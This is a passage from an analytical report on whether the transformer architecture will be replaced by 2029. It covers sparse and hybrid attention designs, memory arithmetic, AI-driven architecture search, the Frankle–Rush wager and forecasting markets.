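In sparse attention, each token draws on only some of the earlier tokens. The simplest form is a sliding window, in which a layer covers only the most recent tokens, for example the last 128. More flexible versions add an indexer, a small network that gives every earlier token or block of tokens a rough score. The attention layer then does its full calculation only for the highest-scoring ones.

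DeepSeek-V4 alternates between two kinds of attention layer. Compressed sparse attention merges the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry, and an indexer selects 1,024 of these entries for the layer to use. Heavily compressed attention merges those of every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all the entries. Both also use the last 128 tokens uncompressed.

At the end of a million-token text, full attention computes a million scores for each query. Compressed sparse attention has 250,000 entries to choose from and computes 1,152 scores, while heavily compressed attention has about 7,800 entries and computes about 7,900 scores. The indexer still compares each new token with all 250,000 entries, so its work grows with the square of the text's length, but it takes less computation than full attention because it compares fewer entries and uses less precise numbers.

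These layers use the same queries, keys, values and softmax as ordinary attention, but with fewer entries. If the indexer selected every entry and the layer merged none, the result would be full attention. The stored memory also grows with the text, unlike that of a fixed-state model. But the model can miss a relevant token if the indexer ranks it too low or the compression blurs it.

### Nine current designs

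The table gives the designs of nine recent open-weight models, mostly as reported by Tan and colleagues. A layer counts as full attention if a token can draw on every earlier token separately. A dash means Tan and colleagues do not give the information.

| Model | Full-attention layers | What replaces the rest | Mixture of experts (total and active parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, June 2026 | None of 61 | Compressed sparse and heavily compressed attention | Yes (1.6 trillion, 49 billion) |
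| Qwen3.5, February 2026 | One in four | Gated DeltaNet (fixed state) | Yes, in the largest version (397 billion, 17 billion) |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | One in four | Kimi Delta Attention (fixed state) | Yes (2.8 trillion, 104 billion) |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | None | Sparse attention | Yes (744 billion, 40 billion) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, August 2026 | None of 45 | 34 layers of Kimi Delta Attention, 11 of sparse attention | Yes (320 billion, 18 billion) |
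| MiMo-V2.6-Pro, September 2026 | 10 of 70 | Sliding window | Yes (1.02 trillion, 42 billion) |
| MiniMax-M3, June 2026 | 3 of 60 | Sparse attention | Yes (428 billion, 23 billion) |
| Nemotron 3, December 2025 | Some (share –) | Mamba (fixed state) | Yes (–) |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, April 2026 | All | Nothing | – (128 billion in total) |

Only the Mistral model uses full attention in every layer. Four of the nine models contain fixed-state layers, and one of these, GLM-5.3-Flash, has no full attention. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also has none, because Alibaba replaced its full-attention layers, originally one in four, with sparse attention late in training. Alibaba reports that on a million tokens the new layers are 7.6 times as fast as full attention at processing input and 4.9 times as fast at generating output.

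### How much memory these designs save

For full attention, the memory needed for stored keys and values, in bytes, is

$$M = 2 \times L \times h \times w \times b \times n$$

The 2 stands for one key and one value, $L$ is the number of full-attention layers, $h$ is the number of key-value sets (called heads) in each layer, $w$ is the width of each head, $b$ is the number of bytes per number, and $n$ is the number of tokens. With 64 layers, 8 heads of width 128 and 2 bytes per number, each token takes up 262,144 bytes. A million tokens of one user's text take up about 262 GB, more than three H100 chips with 80 GB each can hold.

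If only 16 of the 64 layers use full attention, the total falls to about 66 GB. The other 48 layers together need about 13 MB by Raschka's formula for a fixed-state layer, so the attention layers still use almost all the memory. Replacing three quarters of the attention layers can therefore reduce memory use by at most a factor of four.

Changing attention itself can save far more memory than a hybrid saves by replacing three quarters of its layers. If each layer had 64 query heads and stored separate keys and values for each, as in the 2017 design, the model would need eight times as much memory, or 2.1 terabytes. Sharing each set of keys and values among eight query heads reduces this to the 262 GB. DeepSeek estimates that its compressed attention needs only about 2% as much memory as a design with the same 8 sets of keys and values, width and precision. That would reduce the 262 GB to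 about 5 GB.

Developers can reduce this memory use by merging tokens or sharing stored entries between layers, and they can combine these methods with fixed-state layers. Kimi K3, for example, compresses the keys and values in its remaining attention layers. Sparse attention alone does not reduce memory use, because a later token may need an entry that earlier tokens ignored.

The memory needed for long texts is therefore a weaker reason to expect a full replacement than it was in 2023. A fixed-state model still uses less memory once texts are long enough, because even compressed entries accumulate. But at DeepSeek's compression rate, a text of 50 million tokens would need only about as much memory as one of a million tokens did before.

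### How quickly the designs are changing

Tan and colleagues also list 59 model releases from October 2022 to September 2026, 58 of them with a known design. This table sorts those 58 by how they move information between tokens.

| Period | Releases | Full attention in every layer | Some fixed-state layers | Sparse or sliding-window attention, no fixed-state layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 6 | 5 (83%) | 0 | 1 (17%) |
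| 2024–2025 | 25 | 13 (52%) | 6 (24%) | 6 (24%) |
| January–September 2026 | 27 | 5 (19%) | 9 (33%) | 13 (48%) |

Only a minority of releases now use the standard design of 2023. Most of the shift has been to more efficient attention rather than to fixed-state layers. Tan and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, selected the releases by hand, and Alibaba's Qwen models make up six of the nine fixed-state entries in 2026. Without Qwen, the share of releases with fixed-state layers fell from 5 of 22 in 2024–2025 to 3 of 21 in 2026. These numbers are small, and Nvidia, which released three hybrids in 2025, has no entry for 2026.

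Still, the evidence for a general move to fixed-state layers is weaker than the total suggests, because the number of companies with a model that uses them rose only from three to four.

### Why Alibaba switched

The Qwen Team compared three models with 25 billion parameters each, of which 3 billion were active per token. One used full attention in all 28 layers. The other two used full attention in one layer in four. In the remaining layers, one of them used Gated DeltaNet and the other used a sliding window of 128 tokens. The team trained each model on 480 billion tokens and tested it on knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, languages and programming.

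The Gated DeltaNet hybrid averaged 53.8% on nine tests, compared with 51.2% for the sliding-window model and 49.9% for the full-attention model. The hybrid scored higher than full attention on eight tests, with its largest gains in programming across several languages (7.8 points) and multilingual knowledge (7.1 points). It scored 1.3 points lower on the ninth, another programming test.

This 3.9-point gain is larger than the one Nvidia's team measured for its Mamba-2 hybrid, but the sliding-window model, which has no fixed-state memory, achieved about a third of it. All three models followed the Qwen3.5 design, which Alibaba had built around Gated DeltaNet, so the design's settings may have suited the hybrid best. The team cautions that the comparison doesn't isolate which component caused each improvement.

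Alibaba also had to rewrite software to make the hybrid fast. The new code runs Gated DeltaNet two to three times as fast as the old code when processing text, and about twice as fast when computing how to change the parameters.

### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax adopted linear attention earlier and on a larger scale. Its M1 model, from June 2025, had 456 billion parameters and seven linear attention layers for every full-attention layer. In October 2025 the company released M2, with 230 billion parameters and full attention in all 62 layers.

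Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explained in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the company was still working on attention methods that need less computation. He argued that these methods did not yet reliably beat full attention in a commercial system, which has become very complex and has to handle many kinds of use. According to Raschka's more specific summary, linear attention seemed to work for ordinary prompts but had poor accuracy in reasoning and in conversations with many turns. VentureBeat likewise reports that the methods needing less computation damaged multi-hop reasoning, which means connecting clues from different parts of a long text.

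This fits the known weakness of fixed-state layers at recovering details. It also shows why early tests can mislead, since a model can do well on short questions and later fail at the tasks customers pay for. Alibaba found something similar with a smaller change. When its engineers removed the position information from the full-attention layers, the model looked almost the same during pretraining, but after further training it much more often failed to stop writing.

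In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, tscholak (2025), a researcher whose team builds hybrids, wrote that MiniMax had not claimed efficient attention had failed, although some readers took M2 as proof that it had. Later releases suggest it had not. Nine months after Kimi Linear, Moonshot used the same kind of fixed-state layer in Kimi K3, which is 58 times as large. Moonshot's layers correct errors in their memory, which MiniMax's simpler linear attention did not, and K3 has twice M1's share of full-attention layers. Either difference could explain why Moonshot kept its hybrid and MiniMax did not.

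MiniMax followed M2 with M3, released in June 2026, which uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers. The company thus found a design that needs less compute than M2's without returning to a fixed-size memory.

### What the closed laboratories disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about their main models. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI confirmed that the model was a transformer that predicted the next token, but withheld its size and all other details of the architecture, citing competition and safety. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight mixture-of-experts transformers that alternate between full attention and a sliding window of 128 tokens. They may or may not resemble the models behind ChatGPT.

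In 2025, Google described its Gemini 2.5 models as mixture-of-experts transformers but didn't give the number of layers or the kind of attention. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude 4 covers training data and safety tests but not architecture. Raschka classes GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 as transformer-based, but nobody outside the companies can check how the models' layers work.

A company can call a model a "transformer" even if few or none of its layers use full attention. DeepSeek uses the word for a model without any ordinary full-attention layers, and Google could use it for a hybrid. Outsiders can measure how a model's speed and price change with longer texts, but sparse attention and fixed-state layers could produce the same pattern, and a company may process long texts at a loss. Closed models could therefore be ahead of open ones in replacing attention, or they could still use full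 attention in most layers.

Open-weight models are an imperfect guide to closed ones. Ten of the eleven in Tan and colleagues' comparison come from Chinese companies, which have had limited access to the best chips and so have a stronger reason to save memory and computation. A laboratory with more chips might use more of both per token to avoid the kind of problem MiniMax found.

### Whether a hybrid is still a transformer

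Raschka describes Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear as transformers with state-space components. He sees Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 2 and IBM's Granite 4.0 as state-space models with transformer components, but accepts that all four could belong in one category.

How much hybrid models differ from transformers depends on whether one counts layers or parameters. In Kimi K3, three quarters of the layers that move information between tokens are not attention layers. The difference is much smaller when measured by parameters. DeepSeek-V4 has about 97% of its parameters in its experts, and if other large models have similar proportions, replacing most of their attention layers changes only a small share of their parameters.

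Even attention and fixed-size memory are not entirely distinct. Sliding-window attention holds at most a set number of tokens, so its memory does not grow with the length of the text. DeepSeek's engineers write that they can reasonably treat it as a state-space model when managing memory in their running system.

It may be better to classify hybrids by what each part contributes than by its share of the network. Nvidia's experiments suggest that removing a hybrid's attention layers would stop it from copying reliably, while removing its fixed-state layers would lower its test scores by only a few points. By this measure attention is still the most important part, so it is reasonable to call hybrids modified transformers, though they still meet this report's definition of partial replacement.

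### Replacement layer by layer, or absorption

One reading of these designs is that developers have begun replacing the transformer one layer at a time. Within three years, full attention in every layer went from the standard to a minority choice, and some hybrids now have no layers with full attention. If this continues, models will need less and less attention until one can work without any.

The other reading is that developers are adding the useful parts of fixed-state models to the transformer, as they did with mixtures of experts, and keeping attention for the rest. The two readings imply different trends in the share of layers that can retrieve individual tokens, which should keep falling if the transformer is being replaced.

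The share of attention layers has mostly stayed the same so far. Alibaba made one layer in four an attention layer in Qwen3-Next in September 2025, and did the same in its 2.4-trillion-parameter model of August 2026. Moonshot settled on the same ratio, Z.ai chose almost the same one for GLM-5.3-Flash, and MiniMax abandoned a design with one in eight. In sliding-window models, the ratio of local to global layers has also levelled off. Google's Gemma models went from one local layer per global layer in 2024 to five in 2025, and to four or five in 2026. Xiaomi's MiMo models went only from five to six during 2026.

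Absorption therefore fits the current evidence better, and it is consistent with the proof that a fixed-size memory can't copy arbitrarily long texts. But one year is a short time to judge a trend, and a better fixed-state layer could lower the share again.

The models on sale also lag behind research. Researchers published Gated DeltaNet in December 2024, and Alibaba used it in a flagship model 14 months later. Moonshot took nine months to do the same with Kimi Delta Attention, although it had invented the layer and already tested it in a fairly large model. Both companies could keep most of their existing network and software, which a full replacement would not allow.

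A successor described in a paper this year would probably not appear in any current model, even if it worked. Developers also favour designs that run well on existing chips, and they seldom publish the designs they tried and rejected. The lack of a full replacement among the leading models is therefore weak evidence that researchers have not found one. It is stronger evidence that developers will not adopt one in the next year or so, because they usually test a new kind of layer in a smaller model before they build a flagship around it.

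## AI systems that search for new architectures

The delay between publishing a design and using it in a flagship model depends partly on how fast people work. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* argues that AI systems have begun to search for their own successors, and that this will make the next change of architecture faster than any before it. If so, past discovery rates are a poor guide to 2029, because counts of researchers and papers omit the work of agents that run experiments day and night. So far, published searches have found better variants of known designs, with gains about as small as those human researchers have achieved.

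### The search loop

People have mostly improved neural networks by trial and error. They change something, train a model and look at the result. Researchers can automate this search by giving the steps to an AI agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs.

*What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) describes a simple system of this kind. The agent reads the current code and earlier results, makes one change, trains a small model for five minutes and measures its error. It keeps the change if the error has fallen and otherwise restores the old code. One run has about 100 experiments, or a little over eight hours of training.

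The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built AutoResearch, which *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes as a prototype of this loop for a single graphics chip. He ran it on code he had already tuned to reach GPT-2's performance quickly. The agent found about 20 improvements that also worked in larger models and together cut the training time by 11%.

This loop can miss good designs because it rejects changes that help only in combination with others or only after more than five minutes of training. More elaborate systems keep many candidates, not just the best so far.

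### The Evolved Transformer and Primer

Automated architecture search is older than LLM agents. In *The Evolved Transformer* (2019), David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le at Google used an evolutionary program to make random changes to the transformer. The program trained each candidate briefly, then trained only the promising ones further. A small version of the winning design translated as well as a large transformer and had 37.6% fewer parameters than that model. Narang and colleagues did not find this gain in their later tests.

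Searches like this could only combine parts from a list that people had written, and *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* notes that experts had to rebuild the list for every new task. In *Primer* (2021), So and his colleagues loosened this restriction by searching over basic mathematical operations. Most of Primer's gain came from two changes. One squares the output of a common activation function, so that 3 becomes 9 while negative inputs still give zero. The other blends each token's query, key and value with those of the tokens just before it. They reported that Primer needed about a quarter of the training compute of a standard transformer at 500 million parameters.

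Nvidia later used the squared activation in its Nemotron models, so an automated search has already contributed to LLMs, though the architecture the search found, Primer, was still a transformer.

### ASI-Arch

A mostly Shanghai-based team released ASI-Arch in July 2025. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) called it the first demonstration of artificial superintelligence for AI research and compared its designs to Move 37, a famous move that the Go program AlphaGo made against a human champion. A later version has the plainer title *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*.

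ASI-Arch started from DeltaNet, a fixed-state model that corrects errors in its memory. One agent proposed a design and wrote the code, another trained the model and fixed bugs, and a third analysed the results. The system also drew on ideas from nearly 100 papers about linear attention. It chose each new parent design at random from the ten best so far, using this score:

$$\text{fitness} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + \text{judge}\right]$$

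The first two terms measure improvement over DeltaNet in loss and test scores, and $\sigma$ limits the effect of extreme results. The last term is a language model's rating of the design, including its novelty.

| Stage | Designs | Parameters | Training tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 1,773 | About 20 million | 1 billion | 1,350 beat DeltaNet |
| Verification | About 400 | 340 million | 1 billion | 106 counted as improvements |
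| Final test | 5 | 340 million | 15 billion | All five beat three human designs on average |

The first two stages took about 10,000 GPU-hours each, which would cost about $40,000 in total at $2 an hour. The best of the five final designs averaged 48.5% on eight tests, compared with 46.5% for DeltaNet. More than half of that gain came from one test, on which DeltaNet did unusually badly. The lead over Mamba-2, the strongest human design in the comparison, was only 0.7 points. A later paper, *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026), reports 105 improved designs from 1,773 rounds, with a best gain over DeltaNet of 0.97 points.

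The exploration stage was a weak filter, since 76% of the designs passed it. Each model answered 3,500 test questions, so chance alone gives its average score a standard error of about 0.8 points. One finalist beat Gated DeltaNet by only 0.4 points at this stage. Its improvement in loss also shrank from 0.26 at 20 million parameters to 0.05 at 340 million.

Liu, Nan and colleagues also claimed to have found the first scaling law for scientific discovery, because the number of improved designs rose linearly with compute. But this happens in any search with a constant success rate. If one design in 17 beats a fixed baseline, twice as many attempts will yield about twice as many designs that beat it, even if the best design never improves. To establish a scaling law for discovery, the researchers would have to show that the best design keeps improving with more compute.

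The final comparison did not include a transformer, so it is not evidence that ASI-Arch came closer to replacing one. The five finalists are variants of a known design, DeltaNet. They mostly keep its memory and add other paths, such as filters over nearby tokens, with a learned gate to mix them. The evidence also doesn't support the comparison to AlphaGo, which beat a world champion, while these designs beat small research models by a point or two.

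### AlphaEvolve's savings at Google

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has produced more practical results. It uses Gemini models to rewrite programs and keeps the versions that score best. Xu and colleagues point out that its changes usually affect a single function or a short piece of code, so each trial is small and produces a result immediately.

According to *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, AlphaEvolve made one routine used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The routine must therefore have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. Google also used AlphaEvolve to recover 0.7% of its total computing capacity.

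These savings are valuable at Google's scale, but they did not change Gemini's architecture. Faster code for existing models also makes it harder for a successor to compete with them.

### Searches in 2026

The agents of 2026 run on much stronger models. In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) set out to find designs beyond the standard transformer. In one part of the study, 11 agents had 24 hours to arrange known kinds of layer in models with only millions of parameters. The team then enlarged the best arrangements to as many as 3 billion parameters. All 14 designs the search produced were transformers or hybrids of the transformer and Mamba.

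Scripps AI Enablement's *AIRA (AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design)* reports that, at 1 billion parameters, the best transformer its agents found was 2.4% more accurate than Meta's Llama 3.2 design, and the best hybrid was 3.8% more accurate. Much of this gain may not require agents. *Composer* (Acun, 2026) reports that a search framework without them found hybrids up to about 2% more accurate than Llama 3.2.

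In the other part of the study, agents had to write new mechanisms instead of arranging existing layers. This task is closer to what finding a successor to large language models would require, and the agents did less well at it. Their best designs came within 2.3% and 2.6% of the best human results on two tests of long texts, but did not beat them.

In the most recent search, Liu, An and colleagues gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, different scientific backgrounds, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems (*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, October 2026). The agents had 80 attempts to improve Gated DeltaNet-2, a 2026 fixed-state model with separate controls for erasing and writing. They trained and scored 63 candidates with about 150 million parameters each.

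The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a vector $c$ to the memory table $S$. Leaving out some details, the two together predict the value for a new key:

$$\hat{v}_t = c_{t-1} + S_{t-1}k_t$$

The layer compares this prediction with the correct value, then updates the vector $c$ to reduce the error and the table $S$ to reduce what remains. Suppose the prediction is 0, the correct value is 10 and each update halves the remaining error. The update to $c$ adds 5 to the prediction, and the update to $S$ adds 2.5. The vector contributes the same amount to every query, so the 5 is also added to the prediction for a later, unrelated query.

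One agent proposed the vector, building on a published idea, and others refined it. At one point the agents tried updating the table first, which improved text prediction but made retrieval worse. Another agent cited that failure as a reason to reverse the order. The simple loop with one current best design might have discarded the result without using it.

| Test | Gated DeltaNet-2, 150 million | Context-First DeltaNet, 150 million | Gated DeltaNet-2, 1.3 billion | Context-First DeltaNet, 1.3 billion |
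|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Commonsense questions | 43.6% | 43.3% | 52.7% | 54.5% |
| Finding hidden facts | 25.8% | 29.8% | 66.9% | 67.3% |
| Retrieval from real documents | – | – | 32.5% | 33.4% |

As the models grew, the gain at finding hidden facts fell from 4.0 points to 0.4, while the result on commonsense questions improved. At the larger size, the lead on those questions over the best human design, Kimi Delta Attention, which scored 53.9%, was about 0.6 points. As with ASI-Arch, the comparison included no transformers.

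The winner's lead over Gated DeltaNet-2 in retrieval also shrank, from 21 points on the quick test that guided the agents (50.0% against 28.9%) to four points on the full test. An agent that tries many designs tends to find ones that do well on the test it is given, whether or not they are better in general.

### New kinds of design or better variants

None of these searches found a new kind of architecture, partly because they were set up to improve existing designs such as DeltaNet. Liu, An and colleagues allowed changes only to the fixed-state layer, and ASI-Arch had to design attention that scales better with length.

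In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested agents with more freedom. They chose six AI tasks, such as classifying images and forecasting time series, and collected 327 methods designed by humans. They described each method as a set of choices, one for each module of the program, and measured the distance between two methods by counting the modules in which they differed.

Six agents then worked on each task, with and without prepared papers and code. They matched or beat the best human result in 10 of 72 cases, eight of them on the same task. Nearly half of the agents' methods were identical to a human method at this level of detail, and more than 70% differed from the closest human method in at most one module. 96.8% fell within the range of designs that the human methods defined.

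The last figure is weaker evidence against the agents than it seems. If an agent made a choice that no human had made but that fitted an existing module, Yang and colleagues added the choice to the human range. By that rule, replacing recurrence with attention might also have counted as staying within the range. The high share of exact copies is better evidence of imitation, but each agent had only one older chip for 24 hours and could submit at most ten solutions, which encourages safe choices. None of the tasks involved designing a language model, and the agents ran on models older than GPT-6 Astra.

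The GPT-6 Astra experiment is some evidence that imitation can be reduced. When Liu, An and colleagues removed the agents' scientific backgrounds, the best search score fell from 1.04 to 0.54 and stopped improving after the 22nd of 80 attempts. But they compared single runs, so luck may explain part of the difference.

### AI in AI research more broadly

Architecture design is a small part of AI research, and AI systems now do a growing share of the rest. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. Help Net Security reported the same month, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, that people still had to intervene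 in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Meeting that target would leave 21 months until the end of 2029. Alibaba took 14 months to move a new layer from publication to a flagship model, and Moonshot took nine. At that pace, the automated researcher would have to make its discovery within roughly the first seven to 12 months. A full replacement would probably take longer to adopt than a new layer, leaving less time for the discovery.

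Anthropic reported in September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The rise is striking, though the level is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If that 26% took no human time and nothing else held the research back, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much. People still supervised the work, which reduces this gain, but another six months of similar growth would make it much larger.

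Outside tests give mixed results. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports that its agents beat the best published results on six of 20 research tasks, each with a score the agents could try to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Two cases are weak evidence, and Anthropic has since replaced the model, but they suggest that the agents were worse at judging what to study and conclude than at running experiments.

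### Whether AI research speeds itself up

Better AI could do more research, which would produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues examine this feedback loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The idea production function introduced earlier shows when it would speed up. If AI systems do all the research and their effort grows in proportion to the technology level $A$, then $I = A$ and the growth rate becomes

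$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

Progress accelerates if $r = \lambda/\beta$ is greater than 1. Erdil and colleagues' central estimate of $r$ for computer vision is 1.4. At that value the loop would accelerate, but at the low end of their range it would not.

Researchers need chips as well as ideas. Let $k$ be the weight of experimental compute in research, and suppose compute stays fixed. Effort then grows only as $A^{1-k}$, and the loop accelerates if $r(1-k)$ is above 1. With $r = 1.4$ and $k = 0.5$, the product is 0.7, so progress slows. Fixed compute is a pessimistic assumption, because companies keep buying chips and better algorithms let them train more models on the same chips. But Cunningham and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has depended on growing compute, which is a reason not to set $k$ close to zero.

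A loop that accelerates might still keep the transformer, because agents could make transformers cheaper year after year without finding anything to replace them.

### Cheap ideas and expensive tests

An agent can propose a design in minutes, but testing it requires training a model. Xu and colleagues estimate that validating one candidate architecture takes tens to hundreds of GPU-hours, even for small models. If developers increase training tokens in proportion to parameters, a model ten times as large needs 100 times as much compute.

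In the GPT-6 Astra search, each small run took about $1.35 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP by the $6ND$ rule, which would cost about $30 at the chip prices and speeds assumed for neolabs. Training a single 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens took nearly as much compute as all 63 small candidates together. A run at the low estimate of GPT-4o's training compute would cost as much as about 740,000 small runs. Even if OpenAI spent all of the estimated $22.5 billion of its 2026 budget for experiments and other research on such runs, it could afford only about 1,000, however many ideas its agents produced.

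Small tests cannot fully replace large ones, because a design's advantage may grow or disappear with scale. Suppose a laboratory can run ten large tests a year, and one in 100 of the designs that pass its small tests works at full size. Its chance of finding a successor that year is about 10%. Testing ten times as many designs of the same quality at small scale would not change this if the laboratory still ran only ten large tests. If better small tests raised the success rate to one in 20, the chance would rise to about 40%. Agents could therefore help more by predicting which designs will scale than by proposing more of them.

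AI agents could also make it easier to switch to a new architecture, because writing fast software for it is the kind of measurable task that they already do well. Even if a person has the idea for the next architecture, agents might remove much of the software advantage that has helped protect the current one from competitors.

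## What experts, surveys and forecasting markets predict

People who predict a successor to the transformer seldom say when it will come, so nobody can check whether they were right. Two researchers, however, made a bet that comes due on 1 January 2027, in less than three months.

### The wager between Frankle and Rush

Jonathan Frankle, then a professor at Harvard, bet Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, that a "Transformer-like model" would still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks when the bet ended. The bet had about 1,500 days left when Potts (2022) asked Rush about it in *Podcast episode*.

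Rush had been impressed by S4, a state-space model and a forerunner of Mamba. He had also written a talk concluding that almost nothing had changed in transformers since 2017. Datasets and training had improved, but people were still using code close to the 2017 version. He wanted to believe that someone like Albert Gu, who worked on S4 with a fairly small budget, could still come up with something radically new.

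Neither man was neutral. Frankle was chief scientist of MosaicML, which helped customers train transformer models. Rush had a second job at Hugging Face, a company best known for distributing those models, though that job gave him no reason to bet as he did.

Rush told Potts, "I think I'm going to lose this bet." He thought better designs were possible, but that developers of very large models have to plan years ahead and so avoid major changes, even when a better architecture exists. He also expected chip makers to build hardware around the transformer, which would make rival designs still harder to explore. He said the bet was as much about the sociology of science as about language processing.

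Potts suggested that Rush might still win if training became cheap enough for more people to experiment, and Rush agreed. Small experiments are cheap now, but no replacement has emerged among frontier models.

Rush's pessimism has proved more accurate than his reasoning. Large developers did take risks with architecture. DeepSeek changed every main part of the transformer, and Alibaba and Moonshot replaced three quarters of the attention layers in flagship models. They made these changes one part at a time. Rush's account of cautious planning did not rule out this approach, but it gave no reason to expect it.

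### Where the bet stands in October 2026

The result depends on the word "Transformer-like", which Rush and Frankle never defined closely. According to a trader who asked him, Rush accepts that a mixture-of-experts model is a transformer if its experts are transformers. When Potts asked about diffusion models, Rush said he would have to talk to Frankle. Neither exchange includes a ruling on hybrids.

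If a model with some attention layers counts as "Transformer-like", Frankle has nearly won his bet. All eleven leading open-weight models that Tan and colleagues compared can retrieve individual tokens. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cites a survey by Fichtl and colleagues that found no non-transformer in the top ten of any major benchmark. Even a new type of layer has taken far longer than three months to get from a paper to a flagship model, so a design announced this week would almost certainly arrive too late to affect the bet.

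The bet would be hard to settle under a stricter reading, in which attention must move most of the information between tokens. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish enough about their main models for outsiders to count the attention layers, so Rush could be right on this reading and still be unable to collect.

The bet therefore provides little evidence about the years to 2029. Frankle could win on the broad reading even if partial replacement were rapid, and his win wouldn't count against a full replacement in 2028.

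### Why two forecasting sites disagree

In May 2024, two users of the forecasting site Metaculus, will_aldred and elifland, turned the wager into a public question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art*. That October, 13 forecasters together gave transformers a 72% chance of leading on most benchmarks. The forecast later rose to 90%, from 16 forecasters, and by about November 2025 it had reached 98%, from 20.

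Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, have been much less confident. In *Is attention all you need?*, they put the same outcome at 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The April figure is 34 points below the Metaculus forecast, although it dates from closer to the deadline.

The vague wording explains part of the gap between 98% and 64%. Suppose Manifold's traders agreed with the 98% except for the risk that a hybrid leads the benchmarks and the two men decide that hybrids don't count. To arrive at 64%, the traders would have to give that combination a chance of about 35%, for example a 59% chance that a hybrid leads and a 59% chance that the men then rule against it. Both 59% figures look too high, so something else probably contributes to the gap.

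Older questions with clearer wording produced similar forecasts. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* counts anything still recognisable as a modified transformer, and requires a successor to differ from transformers as much as transformers differ from recurrent networks. In December 2025, its 70 traders put the probability of "yes" at 97%. On Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020), which asked about December 2025, 66 forecasters reached 94%. The two communities agreed once the question was clear, but by then there was little time left for a successor to appear.

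Play money accounts for some of the rest. A trader who was sure of "yes" in April 2026 could have bought at 64 and collected 100 in January, a profit of 56% in less than nine months. With real money, traders would compete for that profit until most of it was gone. The Manifold market had drawn only 129 traders and about 25,000 units of play money in total.

The Metaculus forecast also has a weakness, since it comes from only 20 people. The site's list of factors that make "yes" more likely includes attention's quadratic scaling, which is a reason to expect a replacement, and it names PaLM and Megatron, the top models of 2022, as the leading models. Nobody seems to have maintained the page closely. Still, 98% is easier to defend than 64% on the broad reading, because it fits what developers have disclosed.

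One trader on Manifold sold a "no" position after coming to believe that AI researchers would mostly abandon the search for new architectures in favour of better reinforcement learning. If that is right, current investment is not a reason to expect a better algorithm soon, because too little of the money would go to new architectures.

### Forecasts that look beyond the wager

Four other Manifold questions are closer to what a reader wants to know about 2029, and they treat hybrids in four different ways.

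The Manifold market *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* covers computer vision, multimodal learning and time series as well as language. A hybrid with transformer parts doesn't count as a loss for the transformer, so the market would resolve "yes" only if transformers were almost fully replaced.

Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* is a market on whether that model will have a transformer-like architecture. The definition includes models with sparse attention, approximations of attention and extra recurrent layers, so almost every design described so far would qualify. The question's creator will choose the most capable model by personal judgement and wait to resolve the market until the developer reveals the architecture, which may never happen.

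Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* has a lower bar and a deadline of the end of 2026. A diffusion model or a substantial fusion of the transformer with something else can count, but a mixture of experts can't. The new model also has to be much better than earlier LLMs in some important way and about as good at most other tasks.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. A hybrid model counts as a transformer in Manifold's market *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* if attention accounts for more than half the parameters in the layers that mix information between tokens.

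| Question | Source and date | Traders | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will transformers lose dominance by the end of 2027? | Manifold, April 2026 | 6 | 15% |
| Will the best public multimodal model at the end of 2027 be transformer-like? | Manifold, October 2025 | 10 | 63% |
| Will there be a significant new frontier architecture by the end of 2026? | Manifold, April 2026 | 20 | 27% |
| Will the first AGI be a transformer? | Manifold, February 2026 | – | 51% |

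The 15% figure is the most useful of these because it concerns replacement and has a date. If the yearly chance is constant, 15% over the 20 months from April 2026 works out to about 9% a year, or about 26% between now and the end of 2029. This is almost the same as the Lindy estimate of 25%.

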